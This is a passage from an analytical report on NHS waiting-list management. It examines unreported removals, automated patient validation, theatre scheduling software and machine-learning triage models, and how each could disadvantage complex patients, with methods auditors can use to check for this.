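This is good evidence that hospitals are not removing millions of untreated patients from their lists. But hospital activity is a much weaker test than treatment, since a single clinic visit would count. If 27% of the removals between April and November 2025 involved no hospital activity, that would be about 560,000 pathways. The true number is probably lower, and it includes duplicates and people who never came to their first appointment. The recorded reasons cover only about 4% of a year's unreported removals, and the hospitals that record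 them may be those that manage their lists most carefully.

The same analysis weakens a health minister's claim to MPs in June 2026 that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care. That figure is the share of removals that were completed pathways, and only about half of those pathways ended in treatment. Some of the others involved a consultation, which is a form of care, but a patient whom a surgeon has turned down still has not had an operation.

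### The regulator's verdict

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (March 2026) concluded that the waiting-time figures still met official standards. It asked NHS England to explain unreported removals, set out how it would reduce their number, and investigate why pathways close.

Andrew wrote to the regulator in June with a dossier of 26 attempts by MPs from three parties to find out who was leaving the list and why. By his count, four received an answer to their question, 14 received a partial or generic reply and eight received nothing of substance. Andrew is an opposition politician with an interest in making the government look evasive, but the gaps he identified are real.

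The Office for Statistics Regulation largely agreed with him. In a July reply, its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote that the statistics "do not yet clearly distinguish" patients who have been treated from those removed without treatment. They also do not show whether removed patients later rejoin a list, so nobody can use them to estimate how many removals were mistakes. The regulator did credit NHS England with publishing its explanation of unreported removals and a national series of monthly figures.

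In its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, NHS England promised nine weeks of work with hospitals on data quality in summer and autumn 2026 and a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals. It does not appear to have published the results by early December.

Payments for this kind of work have continued in another form. NHS England scheduled "patient-not-present" payments to start on 1 July 2026 and expects them to make hospitals record completed pathways sooner. If they do, unreported removals will fall even if just as many patients leave untreated, because more removals will be recorded as completed pathways.

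### Automated validation

NHS England (2022) traces the national validation programme to October 2020, when hospitals began reviewing their surgical lists. By 2023 the programme covered far more people, and NHS England (2023) asked hospitals to contact and validate, by the end of that October, at least 90% of patients who had waited over 12 weeks. Doing this by hand takes a lot of staff time, so hospitals have turned to software.

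One tool, Patient Led Validation, sends patients a text message or letter asking whether they still need their appointment, and updates the waiting list from their answers. Patients who would rather not reply digitally can phone. Transformation Partners in Health and Care's *Supporting the removal of 8,688 patients from NHS waiting lists* reports that during the tool's two-year development phase, hospitals sent messages about 96,242 pathways, received 66,723 replies and made 8,688 removals. It also reports that hospitals could reach ten to twelve times as many patients as before in the same time. NHS England's *Patient-led validation (PLV) helping free up appointments* reports that 82% of 12,000 patients at one London trust replied.

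The tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, NHS England's national software for combining hospital data, which also supports theatre scheduling. A separate validation product on the platform operates on a much larger scale. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that by March 2026 staff had used this product to review 4,687,428 records and remove 993,477 people. Some of those removed had already been treated.

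If about a tenth of patients no longer need their appointment, it is clearly worth asking patients whether they still need theirs, and doing so frees time for everyone else. The danger is in the 29,519 pathways for which no reply came. If the hospitals had treated silence as a "no", they would have removed more than four times as many pathways as they did.

Hospitals set their own rules for texting patients on the waiting list and for handling those who do not answer. George Eliot Hospital, in the English Midlands, may text patients every 10 weeks but keeps those who do not answer on the list. Croydon Health Services' *Waiting List Validation* describes a text every 12 weeks followed by two reminders. Anyone approving a tool that sends these texts should ask what it does after the last reminder, and whether a person looks at the record before the pathway closes.

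### Who does not reply

The published results of Patient Led Validation do not give reply rates by age, frailty, language, disability or access to a phone. The national figures do not break down removals by complexity, so neither source shows whether complex patients are more likely to lose their place.

Complex patients may be more likely than others to leave the list without treatment. The 84-year-old who came to A&E confused after a fall might not read a text message, or might not understand that her place on the list for eye surgery could depend on answering it. Mr K could receive separate messages about his hip and his heart, answer one and assume that he had dealt with both.

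Doctors have raised similar concerns about GP practices' registers. *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors* (Pye, 2026) reports that NHS England has removed nearly 830,000 people from these registers since November 2025 because they may have moved away. In *Open letter to Dr Amanda Doyle OBE*, Taylor argues that people may fail to answer letters because they are vulnerable, have communication difficulties or unstable housing, or speak little English. This is a campaigner's opinion, and practices lose money when patients come off their registers. Taylor also points out that healthy people may go years without seeing a GP, so failing to reply does not always mean that someone is frail. Losing a GP could still make a mistake on a hospital list harder to correct, because the hospital is supposed to write to the GP when it removes a patient.

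Repeated checks increase the risk that patients who wait a long time will be wrongly removed from the list. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of wrongly removing a patient, and the hospital checks every 12 weeks. A patient treated at week 20 faces one check, while a patient still waiting at week 50 has faced four, with a combined risk of almost 8%. If the hospital keeps passing over complex patients, they will face more checks and therefore a higher risk of wrongful removal, even if they answer messages as reliably as other patients.

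Offering other ways to reply should help. National standards introduced in August 2026 require an update at least every 12 weeks and let patients choose a letter, text or phone call instead of the NHS App, according to FaithAction's *NHS introduces new standards to improve communication with patients* (2026). An auditor can test whether this is enough by comparing the reply and removal rates of complex patients with those of other patients who need the same procedure. Staff should then phone a sample of the people removed without treatment and ask whether they still need it. A hospital can do this only if it has recorded a reason for each removal.

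### Referrals that never reach the list

A hospital can also keep its list short by turning patients back before the waiting-time clock starts. The government encourages GPs to ask a specialist for advice before referring a patient. If the specialist suggests a treatment that the GP can provide, the patient may get help within days and never need to join a list. If the advice is wrong, or the specialist gives it mainly because the clinic is full, the patient goes without care and the hospital's waiting-time figures don't include them.

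The formula for unreported removals cannot detect referrals that are turned back before their clocks start. If the imaginary hospital turned back 100 of this month's 2,000 referrals in this way, its clock starts would fall to 1,900 and its list would end the month at 9,850, but the formula would still give 300 unreported removals.

Some referrals may be lost by accident. When a GP refers a patient through the NHS's electronic system and no appointment is available, the referral joins a separate holding list. Watson and Fisher found that the system automatically drops referrals from this list after 180 days without action. Hospitals are supposed to include these patients in their waiting-list figures but do not always do so, so an unknown number could be waiting, and then dropped, without being counted.

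The best-known case of hidden lists comes from the United States. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs investigated the department's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, which had a target of seeing patients within 14 days. Investigators found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for a primary care appointment but not on the official electronic list. In a sample of 226 veterans, the average wait for a first appointment was 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. The department's head, Eric Shinseki, resigned over the scandal.

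Investigators could find those veterans only by looking beyond the official list. An auditor in England needs to do the same, starting from GPs' referrals and advice requests and tracing what happened to each patient. If the hospital turned back complex patients more often than others with the same problem, the auditor should ask a clinician from outside the service to review a sample of those decisions.

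## Examining a scheduling tool

The checks described so far use hospital records and work the same way whether a clerk or a program booked the patients. When a hospital uses a scheduling program, an auditor can also examine the program itself, ideally before it goes into use.

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) divides a scheduler into two components. Machine learning predicts something about each patient, such as their chance of turning up, and optimisation uses those predictions to build the schedule. In a theatre scheduler, constraints also rule out some schedules, and staff accept or change the result. Complex patients can lose their place in the schedule at any of these points.

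### Predicted duration

The predicted length of an operation determines how much theatre time a patient takes up in the plan. With learned estimates of 130 minutes for Mr K and 75 for the fit patient, Mr K takes up 1.7 times as much.

The difference grows if the scheduler allows for uncertainty, because operations on complex patients tend to vary more in length. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 minutes for the fit patient and 40 for Mr K, and the hospital wants nine operations in ten to finish within their allotted time. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, the scheduler must reserve about 88 minutes for the fit patient and 181 for Mr K. Mr K's slot is then about twice as long as the fit patient's, instead of 1.7 times as long.

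Booking by a crude average can also hurt Mr K. If the hospital books him for the surgeon's average of 90 minutes and his operation takes 130, the session runs 40 minutes late and staff may cancel the last patient. On another day that could be Mr K, if the surgeon likes to start with the quick cases. Scottish Health Technologies Group's *Technology-Enabled Theatre Scheduling Systems* (2023) reports that in March 2023 Scottish hospitals cancelled 2% of planned operations at the last minute for lack of capacity or other non-clinical reasons. A realistic estimate protects complex patients from some of these cancellations, so hiding their extra needs from the scheduler is a poor solution.

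A duration model also learns only from operations that took place. If a hospital has mostly operated on the healthier of its complex patients, the model will have few examples of anyone as ill as Mr K and may underestimate how long his operation will take. An auditor should ask the supplier for the prediction errors for complex patients separately, since the average error across all patients can be low even when the errors for a small group are large.

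### Predicted non-attendance

Many clinics overbook, giving two patients the same slot because they expect one not to come. A scheduler can do this more precisely by predicting each patient's chance of attending. If complex patients miss more appointments, their predicted chances will be lower. However, the best evidence of harm comes from a study of race.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. The standard scheduling method minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the clinician's idle time and overtime. The schedule with the lowest sum puts the patients least likely to attend into an overbooked slot or the slot straight after it.

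Shanklin and colleagues explain the effect with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. The two patients who are not Black have a high predicted chance of attending, and they get the first and last slots. Two of the three Black patients share the 9:30 slot, and the third comes at 10:00. If both 9:30 patients turn up, one of them waits half an hour, and so does the 10:00 patient, if present.

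Suppose each Black patient has a 50% chance of attending, the other two patients are certain to come, and every appointment takes 30 minutes. A Black patient who attends will wait 7.5 minutes on average. The 9:00 patient never waits, and the last patient waits only if all three of the others come, for an average of just under four minutes. The waits differ in this way even though nobody gave the program an instruction about race.

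In the clinic's data, the standard method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris points out that patients often miss appointments for reasons outside their control, such as lack of transport.

The gap could also widen by itself. Samorani, in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, suggests that a bad experience in the waiting room may make patients less engaged and so more likely to miss the next appointment. The model would then learn from that absence and give them a worse slot. This is a hypothesis, but some data fit it. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analysed appointments from 2018 to 2021 at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and found that missed appointments and waits of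 over an hour both varied with income and the number of caregivers. Such a correlation can't show whether the long waits or the missed appointments came first.

Developers are still building tools of this kind. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a model that uses patients' historical demographic data to predict absences so that a clinic can double-book.

### The objective

Samorani and colleagues removed the gap by changing what the scheduler minimised. Their new objective replaced the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group expected to wait longest. The predictions stayed the same. Shanklin and colleagues set out how this compared with other solutions:

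| Scheduling method | Gap in waiting time | Schedule quality compared with the standard method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method | About 30% | – |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% worse |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% worse |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% worse |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% worse |

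Deleting data such as postcode, marital status and employment still left a third of the gap, because patients' past absences correlated with race. The same would probably happen if a hospital deleted age and other illnesses from a duration model, because the planned procedure and earlier admissions would still reveal much about a patient's health.

The fix with the lowest cost to the clinic required giving the program each patient's race. A hospital that wants to protect complex patients may likewise have to identify them in its scheduling program. The results don't show how well that would work, because Samorani and colleagues studied minutes spent in a waiting room, selection by predicted attendance rather than medical complexity, and a clinic's costs rather than a government target.

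Theatre schedulers can be set to maximise different measures, and the choice of measure affects which patients are scheduled. NHS England's measures of theatre productivity for 2024–25 include cases per session and capped touch-time utilisation, which is roughly the share of planned theatre time that staff spend treating patients. Suppose a session lasts 240 minutes and staff need 15 minutes between operations. They could do four 45-minute operations, for 75% utilisation, or two 110-minute operations, for 92%. A scheduler that maximises cases will select the four short operations, while one that maximises utilisation will select the two long ones.

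Utilisation therefore looks safer for complex patients. A scheduler that maximises the number of patients treated on time, as the Moore-Hodgson algorithm does, would postpone the longest cases whenever time ran short. However, a program could also raise utilisation by filling every gap with a short case, if short cases were available. Gooroo praised a national report on theatre productivity for not assuming that "there is always a tiddler to pop on the end".

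An auditor should ask for the tool's objective in writing, including the weight given to each part. A supplier's statement that the tool "optimises theatre use" could describe different objectives.

### Constraints

A constraint is a condition that every plan must satisfy, such as a qualified surgeon, the right equipment or a free critical-care bed. Most constraints exist for safety. But if a patient fails one, the tool never compares that patient with the others, so no weight in the objective can help them.

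Scottish Health Technologies Group describes one Scottish hospital's "Picking List", which selects patients on clinical criteria, preoperative assessment, consent and readiness for scheduling. A fit patient may meet all of these after one visit, but Mr K has to see a cardiologist and an anaesthetist first. If the hospital is slow to arrange those appointments, the scheduler will leave him out each week for a reason that looks entirely clinical. The auditor should ask for a list of everyone the tool could not place, showing which constraint prevented it and how long each person has gone unplaced.

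Managers set some constraints long before the scheduler runs. *Impact of digital surgery scheduling systems on the quality of preoperative care* distinguishes decisions made a year ahead, such as case-mix planning, from the timetable of sessions drawn up months ahead and the adjustments staff make at short notice. If the timetable gives hip surgeons only short sessions, changing how the scheduler's objective treats complex patients won't make room for a long operation.

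Constraints can protect complex patients as well, for instance by reserving some sessions for them.

### Human override

Scheduling tools usually leave the final decision to staff. At a hospital in south-west England, staff submit bookings through scheduling software that alerts them to possible problems, according to NHS England's *Great Western NHS Foundation Trust improves hospital theatre efficiency*.

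This lets a clerk put Mr K back on the list, but only if the clerk notices that he is missing. A draft list shows only the patients selected for it. An alert about an overrun or an empty slot can push staff towards shorter cases, while the screen may not show that the program has left out the same patient for six weeks.

Staff can also reintroduce selection. If a program proposes Mr K and a manager swaps him for two quick cases, the final theatre list will look the same as if the program had never proposed him. An auditor needs both the program's draft and the final list to know whether to correct the program or the manager.

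### Whether learning makes selection worse

A learned model lets a hospital act on finer distinctions between patients. A clerk would have to read both sets of notes to work out that Mr K will take longer than the fit patient, while the model can estimate how long everyone on the list will take with almost no effort from staff.

A program also applies its rule every time. Suppose each week brings a fitter patient of equal urgency, and a clerk books that patient ahead of Mr K six times in ten. If the weeks are independent, the chance that the clerk passes over Mr K for eight weeks running is less than 2%. A program that always takes the shorter case would pass over him all eight times. Some clerks will also remember that they have already put Mr K off twice, whereas a program will take account of earlier postponements only if somebody has built them into it.

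Past selection can then affect the predictions. If a hospital has often cancelled complex patients' operations, a model trained on its records will give similar patients a higher predicted risk of cancellation, so the hospital's own decisions will appear as a property of the patients. A scheduler may then avoid these patients to protect theatre time.

The counterargument is that people can inspect and correct a program. An auditor can read its objective, enter Mr K and the fit patient with the same urgency and clock start, and see which one it books. The auditor can also rerun last year's lists under a different rule, add a limit on postponements and log every draft. None of this is possible with the habits of a clerk who has booked the same surgeon's patients for ten years and may be unaware of those habits.

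This advantage exists only if the hospital has access to the rule and uses it. A supplier may treat the objective as a trade secret. No one can read a learned estimate as they would a rule, although they can test it.

People can also write down their rules without software. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust's *Theatre List Allocation* (2025) sets out a policy of giving theatre sessions to the highest-volume waiting lists, aiming for 97% utilisation. After three months, cases per session had risen. Anyone who reads the policy can see that it could leave too few sessions for a small specialty whose patients each need most of a day in theatre.

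Samorani and colleagues' results support both arguments. Removing the individual predictions eliminated the gap, so learning did create it in that setting. But the comparison schedule treated every patient as equally likely to attend, which an experienced clerk would not do. The best remedy also kept the predictions and changed the objective, with a 1% loss in performance. Learning probably strengthens the effects of an objective, whether good or bad. Nobody appears to have tested clerks and schedulers on the same list of complex patients, so how the two compare in practice is unknown.

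### The theatre tool on the Federated Data Platform

England's most prominent theatre scheduling tool, the Inpatient Care Coordination Solution, runs on the Federated Data Platform. In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract for the platform to a group of suppliers led by the American software company Palantir (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The tool shows staff the waiting list and unused theatre sessions, and helps them book patients. By the end of March 2026, 39 trusts were using its theatre module.

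Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, began using an early version at its two hospitals in January 2022. The trust published its evaluation in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in March 2026. According to Digital Health News' *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study*, bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months, and by 10.9% overall in the period after adoption. Booked utilisation was 15% higher, and actual utilisation 12.2% higher, than the researchers estimated it would have been without the tool. The median cancellation rate stayed at 5.2%.

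Shorter operations alone could raise bookings by that much. If the average operation took 60 minutes, cutting it to 55 would let staff fit 3.8 operations instead of 3.5 into the same theatre time. The Digital Health News report mentions no adjustment for patients' health or the length of their operations, and says the analysis was not designed to separate the operational components of the change.

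The rise in utilisation is some evidence against this explanation. If the hospitals had simply switched to shorter operations, bookings would have risen while the time in use stayed about the same. Instead, both rose by similar amounts, which suggests that staff filled time that had been empty. In that case, Mr K would not have lost theatre time, but the figures don't show whether patients like him got any of the extra time.

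Kanthan Theivendran, an orthopaedic surgeon, raised a more basic problem. Staff could keep using the old booking system throughout the study, and the evaluation had no data on how many people logged in to the new one. This makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool.

In April, *The BMJ*, a sister journal, published an article by Rhiannon Mihranian Osborne that called the data flawed. *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success 'flawed', finds analysis* (Digital Health News, 2026) summarises the dispute. The period before adoption ended in December 2021, when the omicron wave of Covid-19 was causing staff sickness and cancelled operations, so theatre use was likely to recover anyway. Other trusts in the region followed almost the same path. Internal NHS data that *The BMJ* had seen showed "no meaningful difference between FDP adopters and non-adopters".

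Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, called the article "technically accurate, engineered to mislead". He said the baseline was a 45-week trend, the researchers had themselves pointed out the omicron problem, and the journal had not clearly disclosed Osborne's long-standing objection to Palantir. *The BMJ*'s editor, Kamran Abbasi, replied that the study clearly acknowledged its limitations and that such observational research can't establish cause and effect.

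Mosley is right that 45 weeks make a better baseline than one bad month. But the 45 weeks to the end of December 2021 began in mid-February 2021, so the whole baseline falls within the pandemic. The comparison with other trusts is the stronger evidence, and it counts against the tool. Neither side's published case covers who received the operations.

### Counting additional patients

NHS England credits the tool with 111,589 additional theatre patients by March 2026. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* gives the formula:

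Additional patients = cases since adoption − (average weekly cases before adoption × weeks since adoption)

If a trust did 200 operations a week before adoption and 10,500 in the following 50 weeks, the calculation would give 500 additional patients, whether the trust had used its theatres better, hired more surgeons or opened a new theatre. NHS England accepts that the calculation cannot establish cause and effect because it does not control for other variables.

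Every case also counts equally in each trust's figure. A trust that replaced 100 long operations with 200 short ones would report 100 additional patients. The figure could therefore rise because a trust excluded complex patients, or fall because it treated more of them.

Foxglove, a legal campaigning charity, obtained the figures for individual trusts to December 2025. NHS England's *Request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2026) lists 41 trusts with a net total of 110,592 additional patients. Three trusts (Newcastle, Northampton, and Chelsea and Westminster) account for 44% of that total. Operations fell at 13 trusts, by 9,073 altogether. In *How we revealed NHS England claims about Palantir’s FDP delivering benefit*, Foxglove's Squirrell (2026) criticises NHS England for publishing only the total, but concedes that it would be unfair to blame the tool for the falls.

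Digital Health News' *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven* reports the response of Palantir's Stephen Childs, who said the company wanted to apply lessons from the most successful trusts to those where adoption was slower. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust said theatre use depends on many factors besides one IT programme.

NHS England's *Chesterfield Royal Hospital drives theatre efficiency with help from new digital tool* reports that the hospital treated 232 more patients between April and December 2024 than in 2023, a rise of 3.7%. In the figures to December 2025, the trust has 311 fewer patients than expected. Both can be correct because they cover different periods and use different baselines. The case study also reports a 5% rise in scheduled theatre sessions. If those sessions went ahead and were of the usual length, the hospital treated slightly fewer patients per session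 than before.

### Shorter operations in Lothian

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the health of the patients treated before and after a hospital adopted a scheduler. The usual measure is the number of operations, which can mislead even about whether a hospital is doing more surgery. *From Paper to Platform*, a study of a large hospital that introduced electronic booking in 2025, reports a 31% rise in surgery from April to July. But in June, when the new system was already in place, the hospital did 981 operations, slightly fewer than the 990 in April.

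An older evaluation comes closest to checking case mix. The Scottish Health Technologies Group examined Infix, a scheduler that NHS Lothian introduced in four specialties at the start of 2023, and compared 24 weeks of use with 24 weeks from the second half of 2022. The supplier said that Infix would increase the number of operations while keeping the same ratio of major to minor ones. The evaluators did not include that ratio among their outcomes, but they asked for the average length of operations after seeing the pattern in the results.

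| Specialty | Patients per session | Average operation, before and after | Theatre utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes | Rose from 4.06 to 5.13 | 47 and 39 minutes | No significant change |
| Ear, nose and throat | No significant change | 79 and 85 minutes | Rose from 66% to 75% |
| Jaw and face | No significant change | 187 and 180 minutes | No significant change |
| Plastic surgery | No significant change | 77 and 80 minutes | No significant change |

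The Scottish Health Technologies Group suggested that Infix had freed enough time in eye surgery for one more patient per session, and described the length of eye operations as relatively consistent. But shorter operations account for about four-fifths of that increase. Multiplying patients by average operation length gives about 191 minutes of operating per session before Infix and 200 after it. At the old average of 47 minutes, the extra nine minutes would have been enough for only 0.2 more patients.

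This doesn't prove that the hospital passed over complex patients. The surgeons may have become faster, or more people may have needed cataract surgery. The average before the pandemic was 40 minutes, so the second half of 2022 may have been the unusual period. The evaluation has no data on patients' ages or other illnesses, and the length of an operation is only a rough guide to its complexity.

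The ear, nose and throat department may deserve more credit than its number of patients per session suggests. That number did not rise, but staff used more of their theatre time and did longer operations, as they would if they were treating more difficult patients. Anyone who judged Infix only by patients per session would conclude that it had worked in eye surgery but not in ear, nose and throat surgery.

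An auditor can repeat the calculation for any scheduler using cases per session, average operation length and utilisation. If cases per session rise but utilisation does not, the auditor then needs to find out whether the same procedures took less time or the hospital chose different patients.

### Assisted theatre scheduling

NHS England plans to do more than show staff the empty slots. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) reports on a leaked memo of 31 March 2026 in which Ming Tang, NHS England's interim digital chief, listed "assisted theatre scheduling" among the tools due for rollout under the platform's AI roadmap.

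NHS England's *Inpatients CCS* describes this function as "rule-based", with transparent suggestions for theatre sessions up to 12 weeks ahead. If so, it may not use machine learning, and hospitals should be able to read the rule before they adopt it. They should ask in particular whether the tool can hold a long slot for a patient whose tests are unfinished. Twelve weeks would give Mr K time to see his cardiologist and anaesthetist. If the rule covers only patients who are ready now, fitter patients could fill those sessions before he qualifies.

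Hospitals will have to do this checking themselves for some time. NHS England is paying Imperial College Projects £700,000 to evaluate the platform, but doesn't expect the findings until 2029. The government has extended Palantir's contract to March 2029 while it runs a new tender, according to the campaign group EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. It could use the tender to require every bidder to disclose its scheduling rule and to report operation lengths and patients' health alongside the number of cases.

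## Examining a triage tool

A complex patient can lose out at triage, before any scheduler runs, without anybody refusing them treatment.

### From patient record to queue

Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026), in *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, describe a typical model in detail. They used records from the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Phoenix, Arizona, to predict at the end of triage whether doctors would admit each patient. A model of this kind turns a patient into a place in a queue in five steps:

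1. **Inputs.** The model receives 23 facts, including age, main complaint, six vital signs, nine yes-or-no flags for illnesses such as heart failure, and the nurse's urgency level on the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.
2. **Label.** Each of 186,094 past visits comes with the answer the model has to learn, which is whether doctors admitted the patient or sent them home. Here "admitted" includes patients kept in for observation.
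3. **Score.** The model finds patterns that link the inputs to the label, and gives each new patient a number between 0 and 1.
4. **Cut-off.** Anyone who scores above a chosen number counts as a likely admission.
5. **Route.** The hospital decides what follows from this, such as an early request for a bed or a place in a particular stream.

The best of the ten models tested gave a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged one 89% of the time. At its cut-off, it flagged 76.5% of the patients whom doctors admitted and left 84.3% of the others unflagged. At those rates, it would have missed about 4,300 admissions and raised about 6,200 false alarms across the department's 58,151 visits in 2024.

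Brown and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 score, a standard statistic that balances missed patients against false alarms. The score does not account for how much worse it may be to overlook a sick patient than to prepare a bed nobody needs. A hospital that adopts a supplier's default cut-off accepts that trade-off, perhaps without knowing it.

The choice of inputs matters too. The 84-year-old who fell will take a long time because she is confused, takes a blood thinner and lives alone, but Brown and colleagues list none of these facts as inputs.

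### What "admitted" records

The label records a doctor's decision rather than a fact about the patient's illness, and English doctors often made that decision with the four-hour A&E limit in mind. According to the VoxEU summary of the study by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, patients who left A&E in the few minutes before the limit in 2011–13 were more likely to be going to a ward than those who left just after it.

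Some of these patients were sicker, but Gruber and colleagues attributed a rise of 4.6 percentage points to the target itself. Since the expected admission rate was about 38%, this means that roughly one in nine admissions in the last hour before the limit happened because of the target.

A model trained on those records would presumably learn partly who was ill and partly who was about to breach the waiting-time target. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it by training a triage model on English records with and without the admissions that the target caused.

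The same study provides the closest thing to a test. If the extra admissions had reflected illness, they should have been concentrated among patients with severe conditions. But the effect was no larger for severe diagnoses than for mild ones, and it shrank when wards were crowded. Two equally ill patients could therefore have different labels because one arrived on a day with more free beds. The distortion may be smaller in recent records because hospitals now work to a lower target.

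How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that if a label differs from the truth only by random noise, giving the model more information still generally helps. If the errors are systematic, more information can make the model better at predicting the label and worse at predicting the truth. The paper's example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. A person's neighbourhood helps predict arrest, because police patrol some areas more heavily, but it may be little help in predicting whether that person will offend.

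Arrival time could play the same role in A&E. Bobrovitz and colleagues found that patients who came at night or on a Monday were among the most likely to breach the waiting-time target. Suppose these patients are no sicker than others with the same complaint and vital signs, but doctors admit more of them to meet the target. A model that uses arrival time will then predict admissions more accurately but illness less accurately, and the supplier's accuracy figures will improve.

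The error could push complex patients' scores up as well as down. Older patients and those who need many tests are more likely to approach four hours, so the model may overstate their need for a bed. An inflated score could help the 84-year-old if the hospital uses it to find her a bed early. It could also put her in the slow queue, or on a ward when she would have been better off at home with support.

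Brown and colleagues found some evidence that doctors' habits distort the label less than one might fear. Admission rates among the busier clinicians in Phoenix ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%, yet adding the clinician's identity to the models made almost no difference to their accuracy. This can't settle whether time limits distort the label. A limit affects every doctor in a department, so the clinician's identity would not reveal its effect, and the researchers tested the models against the same label they had used for training.

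An auditor can start by plotting the admission rate against time since arrival in the supplier's training data. If the rate jumps just before four hours, the supplier should train a second model on an outcome that the four-hour target affects less, such as death or intensive care within a few days, and show which patients' rankings change. The auditor should also ask which patients the supplier excluded. Brown and colleagues excluded patients who left without being seen, so their model was not trained on this group.

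### When cost stood in for need

A well-known example of a bad label in health care comes from an American algorithm that selected patients for extra help with long-term illness. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

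The program forecast costs well, and about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would have revealed no problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed conventional validation, with cost accepted as a reliable measure. The same could happen with a triage tool that predicts admission very accurately.

Obermeyer's team worked with the program's manufacturer to change the label so that it reflected health as well as cost, which removed 84% of the bias by their measure. Others have since used the same data to look for ways to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) using only 1,024 patients, or 3% of the records. A hospital could therefore compare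 labels this way before it trains a full model.

The case is a weaker guide to what happens to complex patients, because they usually cost more than others and a program that selects for high costs would tend to include them. The method of checking still applies to triage, which is to compare the label with a separate measure of need for each group.

### Missing measurements

Some of the sickest patients have the least complete triage records. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The triage heart rate was missing or implausible in 2.5% of all visits. Among patients who died in hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours, it was missing in 18.3%, presumably because staff put urgent care before record-keeping.

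For most of their models, Brown and colleagues replaced missing measurements with the median, the middle value for all patients. A patient in collapse with no recorded heart rate would then look, on that measure, like a typical visitor. Their best model handled missing values differently and can learn to treat them as a warning. But they are a less reliable warning if nurses also skip measurements for other reasons, such as when a confused patient keeps pulling off the cuff.

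The illness flags have a similar weakness. The researchers took them from the hospital's own records and coded each illness as present or absent, so someone with five long-term illnesses who has never been to that hospital may appear to have none.

### Moving the cut-off

Many departments run a fast stream for patients who should need little time. Suppose a triage tool predicts each patient's chance of admission, and patients below a cut-off go to the fast stream. Twenty-eight people arrive together at a department with four clinicians:

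- 12 have scores below 20% and need 20 minutes each;
- 8 have scores between 20% and 30% and need 30 minutes each;
- 8 have scores above 30% and need 90 minutes each.

The main stream treats its highest-scoring patients first, and all patients can leave as soon as a clinician has finished with them. The manager raises the cut-off from 20% to 30% and moves a clinician to the fast stream to treat the extra patients. New arrivals keep the fast stream busy, so its clinicians never go back to help the main stream.

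| | Cut-off at 20% | Cut-off at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast stream | 12 patients, 1 clinician | 20 patients, 2 clinicians |
| Main stream | 16 patients, 3 clinicians | 8 patients, 2 clinicians |
| All patients out within four hours | 20 of 28 (71%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Highest-scoring patients out within four hours | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Their average wait for a clinician | 79 minutes | 135 minutes |

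The headline figure rises by 14 points, but the patients most likely to need a bed wait almost an hour longer to be seen. The tool's predictions are the same in both columns. If the fast stream were an urgent treatment centre, which counts as type 3, the separate type 1 figure would not show the problem either, as it would be 50% in both columns. This is because the main stream also lost the eight middle patients, most of whom had been leaving late.

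Those eight patients gain from the change on average, but they also face a new risk. If the predictions are right, about two of them will need admission, and they are now in a stream whose staff expect minor injuries such as sprains. The 84-year-old could easily be one of those two if the tool has no information about her confusion.

The highest-scoring patients waited longer because of both the higher cut-off and the third clinician's move out of the main stream. If the clinician had stayed, these patients would have waited no longer than before, although the overall figure would have fallen to 64%. An auditor therefore needs the date of every change to the cut-off and the staffing of each stream before and after it. It is also worth asking why the cut-off changed, particularly if it changed near the end of a month when the hospital was close to its target.

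### Older patients and under-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient too low an urgency rating. Nurses also under-triage patients when they work without software, so judging a tool against perfect triage would be unfair.

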